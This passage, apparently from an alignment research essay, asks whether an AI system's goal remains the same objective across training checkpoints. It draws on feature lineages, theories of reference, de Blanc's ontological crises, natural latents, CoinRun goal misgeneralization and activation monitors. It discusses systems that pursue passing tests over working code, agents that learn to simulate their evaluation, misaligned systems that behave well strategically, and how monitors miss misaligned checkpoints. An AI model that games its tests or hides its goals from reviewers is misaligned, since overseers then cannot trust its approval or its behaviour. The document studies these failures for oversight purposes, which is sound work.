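Even with perfect measurements, close matches between successive checkpoints don't determine how far a feature's direction has turned overall. If the direction turns by 30 degrees at each checkpoint, the same way in one plane, its cosine with its neighbor stays at 0.87, but its cosine with the original falls to 0 after three steps. If each turn is instead toward a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, the cosine with the original after three steps is (cos 30°)³, or about 0.65.

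Firing patterns can drift in the same way, because a correlation is also a cosine. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Two such angles can add up to 120 degrees, whose cosine is −0.5. In general, if the first pattern has correlation r₁₂ with the second, and the second has correlation r₂₃ with the third, then

r₁₃ ≥ r₁₂r₂₃ − √( (1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₂₃²) )

With both correlations at 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. Three small firing patterns reach this limit:

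| Checkpoint | "teachers" | "near" | "desks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The first and second patterns correlate at 0.5, as do the second and third, but the first and third correlate at −0.5. Both 0.5 correlations pass the cut-off that Stecher and colleagues use for their lineages, although the first and third latents have no inputs in common.

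On a realistic sample, where most latents are inactive on nearly every token, the correlation can't fall this low, because two rare latents with no inputs in common have a correlation just below zero. But the correlation of each link would be even higher. If the middle latent is active on the inputs of both the others, in equal amounts, each link has a correlation of about 0.71, so the chain would still pass a stricter cut-off of 0.7.

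### Chains and endpoints

The obvious safeguard against slow drift is to compare the two ends of a lineage directly. In Stecher and colleagues' persistent carriers, the early and final firing patterns were similar, so those lineages hadn't drifted far. But this comparison alone doesn't show whether the network kept the feature throughout or, if the ends differ, whether one feature gradually became the other.

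Chains are also more sensitive to measurement noise. Suppose a latent has a 42% chance of having a counterpart in a second SAE even when the network hasn't changed, as in Paulo and Belrose's test on Pythia-160M. Comparing the two ends directly then succeeds 42% of the time, while a chain of five links succeeds 0.42⁵, or 1.3%, of the time if the links are independent. They probably aren't, because some latents recur with almost every seed and others with hardly any. Long chains will therefore consist mostly of latents that recur across seeds, and finding few such chains is weak evidence that few features persisted. Adding checkpoints reduces the real change in each link but not the noise, so the chain has more chances to break.

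A cut-off on similarity fails as a definition of sameness, as the three firing patterns show. Thomas Reid made the same kind of objection in 1785 to John Locke's view that memory of earlier experiences makes someone the same person over time. Reid described an old general who remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer but has forgotten being flogged as a boy, which the officer still remembered. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general isn't the boy, which is impossible if the test is one of identity.

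Parfit responded by distinguishing two relations. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as memories, and comes in degrees. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so it can hold between a person's childhood and old age even when few direct links remain. For features, endpoint similarity is like connectedness, and a lineage is like continuity. Parfit thought connectedness mattered more. That seems right for someone who wants to apply an old finding to a new checkpoint, since the finding was about the early feature and is useful only as far as the late one resembles it. A lineage is better for explaining where the late feature came from.

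## What a goal refers to when its concepts are replaced

A reviewer has to know which things in the world two features refer to before carrying over a goal's approval from one checkpoint to another. Neither a lineage nor a similarity score establishes this.

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, argues that two identical inner states can refer to different things. He imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and rain is XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes like H₂O. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts, yet Oscar's word "water" referred to H₂O and his double's referred to XYZ.

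If people on the two planets had written the same texts, training on those texts from the same random start would produce identical networks. Their features for "water" would have the same direction, firing pattern and causal effects, and would play the same role in the network's behavior. If these features refer to anything, Putnam's argument implies that one refers to H₂O and the other to XYZ. Matching on all four criteria therefore doesn't establish that two features refer to the same thing unless the researcher also knows something about the networks' history or surroundings. Block adds a second factor to functional-role semantics for much the same reason. Philosophers disagree about which facts outside the network matter.

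### Reference fixed by samples

Putnam's own answer is that people introduce a word like "water" by pointing to samples. The word then applies to whatever shares the samples' important properties, even if nobody knows yet what those properties are. Archimedes, for example, might have mistaken some other metal for gold because his tests couldn't distinguish them, but Putnam thinks Archimedes' word for gold never applied to that metal. Better tests have changed how people recognize gold, but not what the word refers to. Saul Kripke held a similar view of names. A description may help introduce a name, but the name still refers to the same thing when we imagine situations where the description doesn't fit it.

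Applied to a network, this view treats the training examples that formed a feature as its samples. Further training can then correct a detector without changing what it refers to. If the early detector for phrase endings was sometimes active in the middle of a phrase, those activations were errors about phrase endings, just as Archimedes would have been wrong about gold.

But samples alone don't determine which of their properties are important. Putnam thinks the important property is usually their hidden structure, but that importance depends on people's interests. Unlike a speaker who points to a glass of water, a training run has no such interests. If every program that shaped a coding system's goal both worked and passed its tests, "the program works" and "the tests pass" fit the samples equally well.

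Further training also adds samples, and it is unclear how many new ones it takes to change the reference. Thomas Kuhn, who thought that scientific revolutions change what terms refer to, disagreed with Putnam about whether terms like "gold" can change their reference. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* concludes that they can, but that nobody has conclusively shown that a change of theory causes this. In *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, Hao describes another common complaint, that causal theories make reference too easy and can't explain why some terms fail to refer. A researcher who relied only on an unbroken causal history would have the same problem, since every late feature has one.

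### Reference fixed by function

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) also appeals to history, but to the history of what something has been good for. In the basic case, an item has the function of doing something if it is a copy of earlier items that did it, and it exists partly because they did. The heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts did so, which helped their owners survive and reproduce. A diseased heart has this function even if it can't pump. The definition also covers learned behaviors, so it doesn't depend on biological evolution.

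We can get from functions to reference by asking what a state must correspond to for the parts that use it to succeed. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* gives the example of monkeys that run into trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. The first call represents a leopard and the second an eagle, because running into trees helps the monkeys survive leopards and looking up helps them survive eagles. In a network, the later layers play the role of the listeners. Suppose they respond to a feature by making the verb plural, and training kept the feature because this improved predictions when the subject was plural. The feature then represents plural subjects, and it misrepresents when it is active on a noun that isn't a plural subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that philosophers often regard the capacity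 to misrepresent as essential to representation.

Each checkpoint is a modified copy of the one before it, so a feature can inherit its function. If later layers begin to use the feature for something else, and training keeps it because of the new use, it acquires a new function and probably a new referent. This could happen without any change in the feature's direction.

Two identical networks could therefore have features with different functions. Millikan accepts a similar consequence for people. If molecules came together by accident to form an exact double of someone, the double's heart would have no function, because it would have no history. Millikan compares the case to fool's gold, which has the usual signs of gold but isn't gold.

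The functional view also gives a reason to think the coding system's objective was passing the tests rather than writing programs that worked. If training rewarded the system whenever the tests passed, then training kept the goal representation because the representation led to passing tests, whatever the developers had hoped for. This reason isn't decisive, because the system passed the tests by writing programs that worked, and that also helps explain why training kept the representation.

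### Quine's indeterminacy

A more radical possibility is that there is no fact about what a representation refers to. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might refer to rabbits, undetached rabbit parts, or brief stages of rabbits' lives. All of these are present on the same occasions, so pointing can't distinguish them. To ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, the linguist would first have to translate "the same", and different translations of that phrase would make the speakers' replies fit different meanings of "gavagai". Quine concludes that several translations can fit all the evidence and that no further fact makes one of them correct.

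If the same is true of networks, researchers could translate an early checkpoint's concepts into a late one's in several ways, and none would be uniquely right. This would be a problem for a goal only if the choice of translation affected what the system should do, and for many goals it would not. A system whose goal is to have a rabbit in the garden will do the same thing if its concept refers to undetached rabbit parts, because nobody can put one in the garden without the other. If the goal is to have as many rabbits as possible, the difference could matter, since a system that counts parts might choose the animals with the most parts.

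### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asks what should happen to an agent's definite goal when the agent adopts a new ontology, the set of entities and variables in its model of the world. In one example, an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, where atoms aren't clearly defined objects, it may no longer be able to tell which states satisfy its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. Designers could avoid it by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. He finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and an agent might manipulate its inputs instead of changing the world.

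His solution is to translate the goal. Let U(s) be the utility of state s in the old model, and let φ be a map from the new model's states to the old model's. The utility of a new state s is then

U(φ(s))

The map can also spread a new state's probability over several old states, in which case the new state gets the average of their utilities.

To find φ, de Blanc assumes that each model has a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensory signal in each state. He also looks for a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones. (He writes it as φ⁻¹, although it may not be a true inverse.) The two maps should allow either model to simulate the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the result back,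 it should get nearly the same prediction as the new model gives directly. The maps minimize

Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over the columns of the matrices. The last two terms follow de Blanc's description in words, because the matrices in his printed formula don't have compatible sizes there.

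De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares. The agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The second column below shows the map that De Blanc's program found. The third column gives the translated utility for the agent's goal, and the last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing on the third of the old squares.

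| New square | Old square | Goal: right end | Goal: third old square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For de Blanc's goal, the result is the expected one. He finds it less plausible that the agent should stop one square short of the right end, on the grounds that the corridor is longer than it thought and this square is three steps from the left end, as the old goal was. The agent's vision rules this out, because it could see the right end from the old goal square but can see neither end from this square.

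The other goal is harder to translate. The third old square was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the longer corridor, the first description fits the third square and the second fits the fourth. The procedure favors the fourth because it matches squares next to an end in the old corridor with squares next to an end in the new one, but the old goal gives no reason to choose one description over the other.

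De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models of this kind and takes too much computation for large ones. The search found several local optima, and the map in the table is the best of ten runs. He leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or actions change, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, or when the states are continuous.

A neural network doesn't come with a list of its states and their utilities. Training also changes the goal representation in whatever way improves the training score, rather than by applying a translation procedure. The translated utility U(φ(s)) is therefore a standard for judging whether the network kept its objective, but training may not preserve that objective.

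### Natural latents

De Blanc's procedure always produces a translation, even if the new model has no good counterpart for the old concept. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a good counterpart is guaranteed to exist. They credit Quine with popularizing the underlying problem, that models with quite different internal structures can make exactly the same predictions. In their setup, Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Statisticians call these variables latents, but they are different from the latents of an SAE.

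A hidden variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given the variable's value, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines the variable's value, and so does X₂ alone.

Temperature is an approximate example. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium. Temperature meets the redundancy condition because either state alone gives a precise estimate of it. It also meets the mediation condition because, given the temperature, one state provides almost no further information about the other.

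Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of any variable of Bob's that meets the mediation condition. To see why, suppose that the gas is at either 300 or 400 kelvin, and that some value b of Bob's variable is compatible with both. Mediation requires the two regions to be independent given b, but measuring the first would still reveal the temperature of the second. Each value of Bob's variable must therefore go with exactly one temperature, even if Bob describes the gas in completely different terms.

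Redundancy means that Alice's variable equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Because Alice and Bob agree about the observations, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also equal in Bob's model. They must be independent given Bob's variable, and a quantity that is independent of itself is constant, so Alice's variable has only one possible value for each value of Bob's.

They also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his hidden variable, because once he knows X₁, X₂ gives him no further information about it. He can also use X₂, for the same reason. So if Alice's variable is a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

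The result holds approximately when its conditions hold only approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the experiment. The two majorities usually agree, but not always, and knowing the second set of flips leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first majority. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, compared with about 1 bit without any information.

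Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined from either observation alone and accounts for all the dependence between them.

### When two checkpoints meet the assumptions

The theorem requires checkpoints to agree only in their predictions about the chosen observations, and the argument above requires even less. Checkpoints from different stages of training don't agree in their predictions overall, because pretraining makes a network's predictions more accurate, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are meant to change them.

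For example, let X₁ and X₂ be the two halves of a document, and let the early concept be the document's language. Either half alone reveals the language. The late checkpoint only has to treat the halves as being in the same language, and it can do so even if it predicts individual words very differently from the early checkpoint.

Language isn't a natural latent here, because the two halves also share a topic and so aren't independent given the language. The guarantee still holds, because it requires only redundancy for the old concept and mediation for the new variable. If both variables met both conditions, each would be a function of the other, and the late concept would be a relabeling of the early one.

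A single SAE latent is unlikely to meet the mediation condition in the late network, because it would have to carry everything the two halves have in common. The network's complete internal state after reading the first half does meet it, since the network predicts the second half from that state alone. The theorem therefore implies that the language is a function of that state. But the function could be complicated and involve thousands of features, so the theorem doesn't show that any one of them is the old feature. It also doesn't show that the network uses the information, or that a goal once stated in terms of the old concept still depends on it.

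The guarantee also stops holding when the two observations disagree. If the left half of a container is at 290 kelvin and the right half is at 310, a system whose goal is to keep "the temperature" at 300 has succeeded if "the temperature" means the average and failed if it means the temperature of each half. Similarly, let X₁ be a program's test results and X₂ what happens when people use it. As long as the two agree, either one shows whether the program is good. Once a model learns that a program can pass its tests and still work badly for its users, its single concept of a good program is replaced by two concepts, one for passing tests and one for working well in use.

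### Renaming, refinement and splits

Whether the old goal still has a definite objective depends on how the new concepts are related to the old one. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) provides a simple way to describe this. It represents an ontology as a function λ that gives each situation ξ a list of feature values. If λ̂ is another ontology, a linear ontology translation from λ̂ to λ is a matrix Ψ such that

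Ψλ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) for every situation ξ

Below, λ is the early model and λ̂ is the late one. The early model has a single feature for good programs, which is either 1 or 0, and the researcher looks for a Ψ that works in every situation the early model could represent.

| Replacement | New values when the old value is 1 | New values when the old value is 0 | Possible translations to the old value |
|---|---|---|---|
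| Renaming | 2 | 0 | 0.5 × new |
| Refinement | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (0, 0) | first + second |
| Split | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | p × first + (1 − p) × second, for any p |

In a renaming, one new concept replaces the old one and applies to the same things. Rotating the whole activation space is a renaming, and so is changing its scale, as in the table. The old concept has only one translation, so the objective is as definite as before.

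In a refinement, the new model divides the old concept into finer parts. Suppose it has one feature for good websites and another for good phone apps, and every good program is one or the other. Both features count fully toward the old concept, so the concept again has only one translation. De Blanc's temperature agent may face a refinement. If each state in the new physics has a single temperature, many new states correspond to one old state, but the agent can still tell which ones satisfy its goal.

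In a split, the old concept covered two things that always occurred together, and the new model can tell them apart. Suppose the first new feature is "the tests pass" and the second is "the program works". A program that passes its tests but doesn't work has new values (1, 0), which translate to p. In the old situations, both features are 1 or both are 0, so every value of p fits perfectly. The old concept, together with everything the old model could represent, therefore doesn't determine whether this program satisfies the goal.

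The old goal still has a definite objective after a renaming or a refinement, because every new state corresponds to exactly one old state. Training might change the goal, for example by making the system care only about websites, but the new objective would also be definite, so a researcher could say exactly what had changed. After a split, the researcher can't say which new objective would count as keeping the old one.

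Some splits make no difference to a particular goal. In de Blanc's corridor, the new middle square could correspond to either of two old squares. Neither was at the right end, so the goal of standing at the right end gives the new square a utility of 0 either way.

The same discovery can also be a refinement for one purpose and a split for another. According to Longy, in *Do we need two notions of natural kind*, "jade" seemed to name a single natural kind until the 1860s. Chemists found that the word applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which Putnam explains have the same texture despite their different compositions. The discovery was a refinement for someone who wants a carving with that texture, because either mineral will do, but a split for someone who wanted the one mineral that all jade was supposed to be.

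Physics provides a clearer split. Newton's "mass" corresponds to two quantities in relativity. Proper mass is the same for every observer, while relativistic mass increases with speed:

relativistic mass = proper mass / √(1 − v²/c²)

where v is the speed and c is the speed of light. At 300 kilometers per second, the two differ by less than one part in a million. At 60% of the speed of light, a particle with a proper mass of 1 has a relativistic mass of 1.25. If a machine built on Newtonian physics has the goal of keeping the particle's mass below 1.1, it has succeeded by one measure and failed by the other.

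Philosophers of science disagree about what "mass" referred to before the split. Kuhn, quoted in *Meaning spaces*, denied that the laws physicists derive from relativity for slow-moving objects are really Newton's laws. Schurz (2011), in *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth*, argues that, under natural conditions, the expressions responsible for an old theory's success correspond to expressions in its successor wherever both theories succeed. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, proposes judging whether a term in physics refers by checking whether its supposed referent can be specified within the range where the theory is accurate. Neither proposal would settle the coding system's objective, because "the tests pass" and "the program works" both have a counterpart in the old situations and never differ there.

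Hartry Field's answer in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) seems to fit such goals best. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it as the view that Newtonians' "mass" partially referred to both quantities without determinately referring to either. If the same is true of the coding system's goal, a program that works and passes its tests satisfies the old objective, and a program that does neither fails it. If a program passes its tests but doesn't work, it is indeterminate whether it satisfies the old objective. A reviewer who approved the old objective has not yet approved either of its successors.

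## Which criterion shows that a goal is still the same objective

If two outcomes always occurred together in training, a network's old goal may not have favored either one. But the network could also have favored one without anyone noticing, because it never had to choose between them. A researcher can look for such a preference by giving the network that choice at both checkpoints.

A reviewer's approval of a goal carries over to a later checkpoint only if the goal representation still stands for the same outcome and still controls the network's choices. Either can change without the other. An agent in a video game might still represent a coin as something to reach but nearly always act on a newer goal. Or the representation might still control the agent's movements but, after more training, stand for the place where the coin usually is instead of the coin.

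### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a single coin at the far right, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one that training rewarded.

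The number of coins an agent collects is poor evidence about its goal, because an agent heading for the end of the level often runs into the coin by accident. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests the difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

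Behavior on the training levels can't decide between the two goals at all. Langosco and colleagues use Bayes' rule to infer an agent's goal from a trajectory τ, the record of what it did. For the two candidates here, the rule gives

P(coin | τ) / P(end | τ) = [ P(τ | coin) / P(τ | end) ] × [ P(coin) / P(end) ]

A common choice is to make P(τ | goal) proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is the total reward the trajectory would earn under that goal. On the training levels, every trajectory that reaches the coin also reaches the end, so both goals give it the same reward. The first ratio on the right is then 1, so observing more trajectories on these levels doesn't change the odds.

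Measuring features on the same levels doesn't help either, because a feature for the coin and a feature for the end wall would fire in the same pattern and have the same effect on those levels. A researcher could check which pixels activate a feature, but that amounts to testing it on altered images.

A little variety in training can separate the goals. Langosco and colleagues found much less misgeneralization when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level learned to reach coins anywhere. In both experiments, the agents trained on the varied levels from the start, so the results don't show how easily later training would change a goal an agent already had.

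The coding system has the same problem when graders or tests decide its reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that an agent may learn to simulate the evaluation rather than to be honest, even if every evaluation during training is correct.

### Testing the four criteria

A criterion is necessary if the feature must meet it for the objective to stay the same. It is sufficient if meeting it guarantees that the objective is the same.

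Keeping the same direction is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping the same objective. The activation space can rotate while the agent continues to seek the coin, and an unchanged direction can acquire the opposite effect or become active when the agent sees the end wall instead. Developers sometimes freeze the later layers and train only the earlier ones. An unchanged direction should then influence the agent's choices in much the same way, but it could still become active when the agent sees the wall.

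The firing-pattern criterion addresses what the feature detects. Even if the firing patterns at both checkpoints matched on every possible input, not just on the training levels, that would show only that the feature still detects the coin, which an agent also has to do to avoid the coin. Some goal representations may not be detectors at all. An agent that seeks the coin before seeing it could have an internal state for this goal that is active on every input, and the firing pattern would be the same if the state stood for the wall. Nor do the firing patterns have to match for the goal to be the same, since a detector can become more accurate without the goal changing.

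Causal effects can show that a feature controls behavior, which firing patterns can't, but the result depends on which output is compared. An agent that has learned a shortcut may press different buttons to reach the same coin, so comparing button presses would wrongly suggest that its goal had changed. The best version of the criterion compares which outcome the agent reaches with and without the feature, on levels that separate the possible outcomes. This also shows when a newer feature outweighs the old one, because the agent then goes elsewhere. A feature can still represent the same objective without meeting this criterion, because if a second feature can produce the same behavior, removing the first may change nothing.

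The role criterion allows for such backups, since it counts whichever units do the job. If the job is to make the agent go to the coin wherever it is, keeping the role is necessary and, in nearly every case, sufficient for keeping the objective. The exceptions resemble Putnam's two kinds of water, because two objectives could differ even if no choice the agent can now make would reveal the difference. A defender of the criterion can say that a reviewer needn't worry about such a difference until the agent learns to tell the outcomes apart. A more practical difficulty is that this description of the role already includes the objective, so the researcher still needs the choices and interventions from the best causal test to show that the role is the same.

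### A coin feature that becomes two features

All the numbers in this example are invented. At an early checkpoint, an agent has a feature G that is active when either the coin or the end wall is in view. Further training reorganizes the network, and the late checkpoint has a feature C for the coin and a feature E for the wall. On the training levels, all three have the same firing pattern. The researcher therefore makes images that show the coin and the wall separately:

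| Feature | Coin only | Wall only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G (early) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C (late) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| E (late) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

G has a correlation of 0.58 with C and also with E, so firing patterns can't show which of them inherited the goal.

Next, the researcher builds 100 test levels that begin at a fork, with the coin on one branch and the wall at the same distance on the other. Each level ends when the agent reaches either one. The wall is on the left in half the levels, so an agent that only moves right won't always reach it. The early agent goes to the wall in 85 levels and to the coin in 15, which suggests that its goal was to reach the wall. The researcher then runs the late agent three times: intact, without C, and without E. The table shows four possible results.

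| Wall reached, intact | Wall reached without C | Wall reached without E | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | 88 | 47 | Same objective, now carried by E |
| 14 | 52 | 12 | The objective has changed to the coin, carried by C |
| 50 | 88 | 13 | The agent now pursues both, through separate features |
| 86 | 85 | 87 | Undecided |

In the first row, removing E leaves the agent choosing almost at random, while removing C makes no real difference. The drop from 86 to 47 is more than six standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the last row, the agent still makes its old choice, but neither feature seems to produce it. C and E might each be able to produce the choice when the other is removed, or the goal might depend on something else. Removing both at once would help distinguish these possibilities.

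Two other results would leave the matter undecided. If the early agent had gone to the coin and the wall equally often, its goal might have been to reach either one, or it might not have distinguished them. The late agent's choices couldn't show which was true. If removing E made the agent fall into pits, the removal would have damaged its ability to play. To rule this out, the researcher should also remove E on ordinary levels, and remove random features for comparison.

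Removing a feature shows that the agent needs it, but not that the feature determines where the agent goes. An interchange intervention would be a stronger test. The researcher replaces E's activity with the activity E has in a level where the wall is somewhere else, then checks whether the agent goes to that other location.

### Goal representations in trained networks

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this kind of replacement in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied a maze-solving agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese always near the top right corner. About halfway through the network, they found 11 of 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations, that track the cheese's location. They replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at a fork changed in 40% of cases if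 the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mostly through the location of the cheese.

Moving the cheese redirected the agent more effectively than editing the 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. If further training made the agent rely more on those parts, a researcher who followed only the channels could conclude that the agent had lost a goal it still had.

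Researchers know less about goals in language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to move to a goal square on a grid described in text. A nonlinear probe of the model's activations identified 83 to 99% of goal squares, depending on grid size, but it also marked neighboring squares as goals. The probe's overall accuracy at identifying squares fell from 75% to 60% after the model reasoned in writing about its next move. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the representation from the layout of the grid to the next action. The prompt specified the same goal throughout, so a goal can become harder to decode from activations without changing.

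Finding the goal's location in the activations doesn't show that the model is pursuing it, because a model told to avoid the square would also need to represent its location. In preliminary attempts, editing the model's activations changed its moves only when every layer was edited at once.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between information and control in the same model. The activations on the last few words of the model's reasoning let them predict fairly well how firmly it had settled on a move. But adding a direction for a particular move to those activations produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, no better than a random direction. Replacing the activations entirely with those from a decision that led to another move produced that move in 20.8% of cases. Editing the text worked much better. When they added a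 sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it in at least 90% of cases, unless it was already more than 95% confident. This model may therefore carry its goal from one step to the next partly through its own written reasoning, which a search for features would miss.

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes small networks trained to predict the moves of agents that visit colored squares in a set order. Linear probes could decode an agent's current subgoal, the next part of its route, from a network's activations, but probes near the output became less accurate when the network was trained beyond 100,000 steps. Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a controller for each subgoal, a small component that alters the activations so that the network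 produces moves toward that subgoal. Training the network longer generally made the controllers work better on new sequences of subgoals.

The controllers acted on the middle layers, where the network may represent subgoals differently than it does near the output. A researcher who relied on probes near the output might conclude that the network was losing its subgoals just as it was becoming easier to direct toward them. Because each network had its own probes and controllers, the results don't show that any particular subgoal representation persisted.

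### Goals and traits across stages of training

Three studies from 2026 follow goals or related traits through training, but none tests whether an internal feature still represents the same objective.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to a behavioral criterion. They trained agents to reach an object of one color and shape in a maze, then trained most of them again on a second object. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Agents still valued the color and shape of their first goal after training on the second. When the two goals shared a color or shape, agents valued the second goal's new attribute less than they otherwise would have.

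Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its color and shape. If all colors and shapes are equally easy to learn, and learning one doesn't affect the others, training on a goal changes the values to

w′ = w + φ (V − φ · w) / ‖φ‖²

where w lists the old values, φ has a 1 for the goal's color and shape and 0 elsewhere, and V is the value at which training stops. Let V be 4 and all values start at 0. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 2 each. Training next on a black cross gives black and cross 2 each, and the red diamond is still worth 4. If the second goal is a red cross instead, it already has a value of 2 because it is red, so training adds only 1 to red and 1 to cross. In this model, an agent can learn a new goal perfectly and keep the old one. But Brown and Young didn't look inside the networks, so they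 can't say what carried the old goal.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed internal directions across checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. They computed a direction for each of four traits, including evil and sycophancy, by taking the average activation on text expressing the trait and subtracting the average on text expressing its opposite. They could compute these directions after just 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but adding them to the finished chat model's activations still made it express the traits more. In a second model, Apertus-8B, most early directions for evil had almost no effect on the chat version.

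The content of the traits also shifted. In the text used to compute the direction for evil, harm done for pleasure became more common early in training. Harming someone for pleasure is a different objective from harming them as a means to something else, but text of either kind can score highly for evil. A higher score after steering therefore doesn't show that the early and late directions represent the same objective.

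Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect this during training. The method computes directions for seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking, in the original model, then measures how far the average activation on 115 neutral prompts has moved along these fixed directions at each later checkpoint. Using these seven numbers, the monitor caught all but 4 of 217 checkpoints at which more than 6% of the model's answers were misaligned, and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 251. But a monitor calibrated on other models missed every misaligned checkpoint of a larger Qwen model, and a recalibrated one missed 16.4%. The method is useful for deciding which checkpoints to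 test, but Nghiem and colleagues warn against treating the seven directions as measures of seven separate traits. A change along the power-seeking direction doesn't show what the model is trying to achieve.

### The strongest proposal

The best evidence for an unchanged objective would show that both checkpoints make the same choices in situations where the rival objectives would lead to different ones. It would also use interventions to show that the candidate feature produces those choices at each checkpoint.

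An agent's choices alone don't show that its goal is the same, because different goals can lead to the same choices. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with misaligned goals might behave well when that serves its goals. Interventions on one feature aren't enough either, because other features may decide what the agent does. When both kinds of evidence agree, a changed objective would go undetected only if it produced the same choices as the old one in every test and also acted through the same feature or its successor.

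Brown and Young report the network's choices but no interventions, while Mini and colleagues intervene on a single trained network. A natural next study would look for features that track the goal object after each of Brown and Young's training stages, and test which of them determine whether the network pursues the old goal or the new one.

### Rivals that nobody has thought of

The proposal requires the researcher to think of the rival objectives first, and it is easy to miss one. In CoinRun, levels with the coin in the middle separate the coin from the end of the level, but they don't show whether the agent's objective is to reach the end wall or just to move right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

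In theory, a researcher can avoid listing rival objectives by choosing the tests systematically. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an agent that prefers outcome x to outcome y until x is 11 steps away and y only 4. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10% (a figure invented for illustration), y must be worth about 0.9⁷ times as much as x, or roughly half. The paper proves that an experimenter who can design any environment can determine the agent's rewards to any precision, and that the number of experiments grows only logarithmically with that precision.

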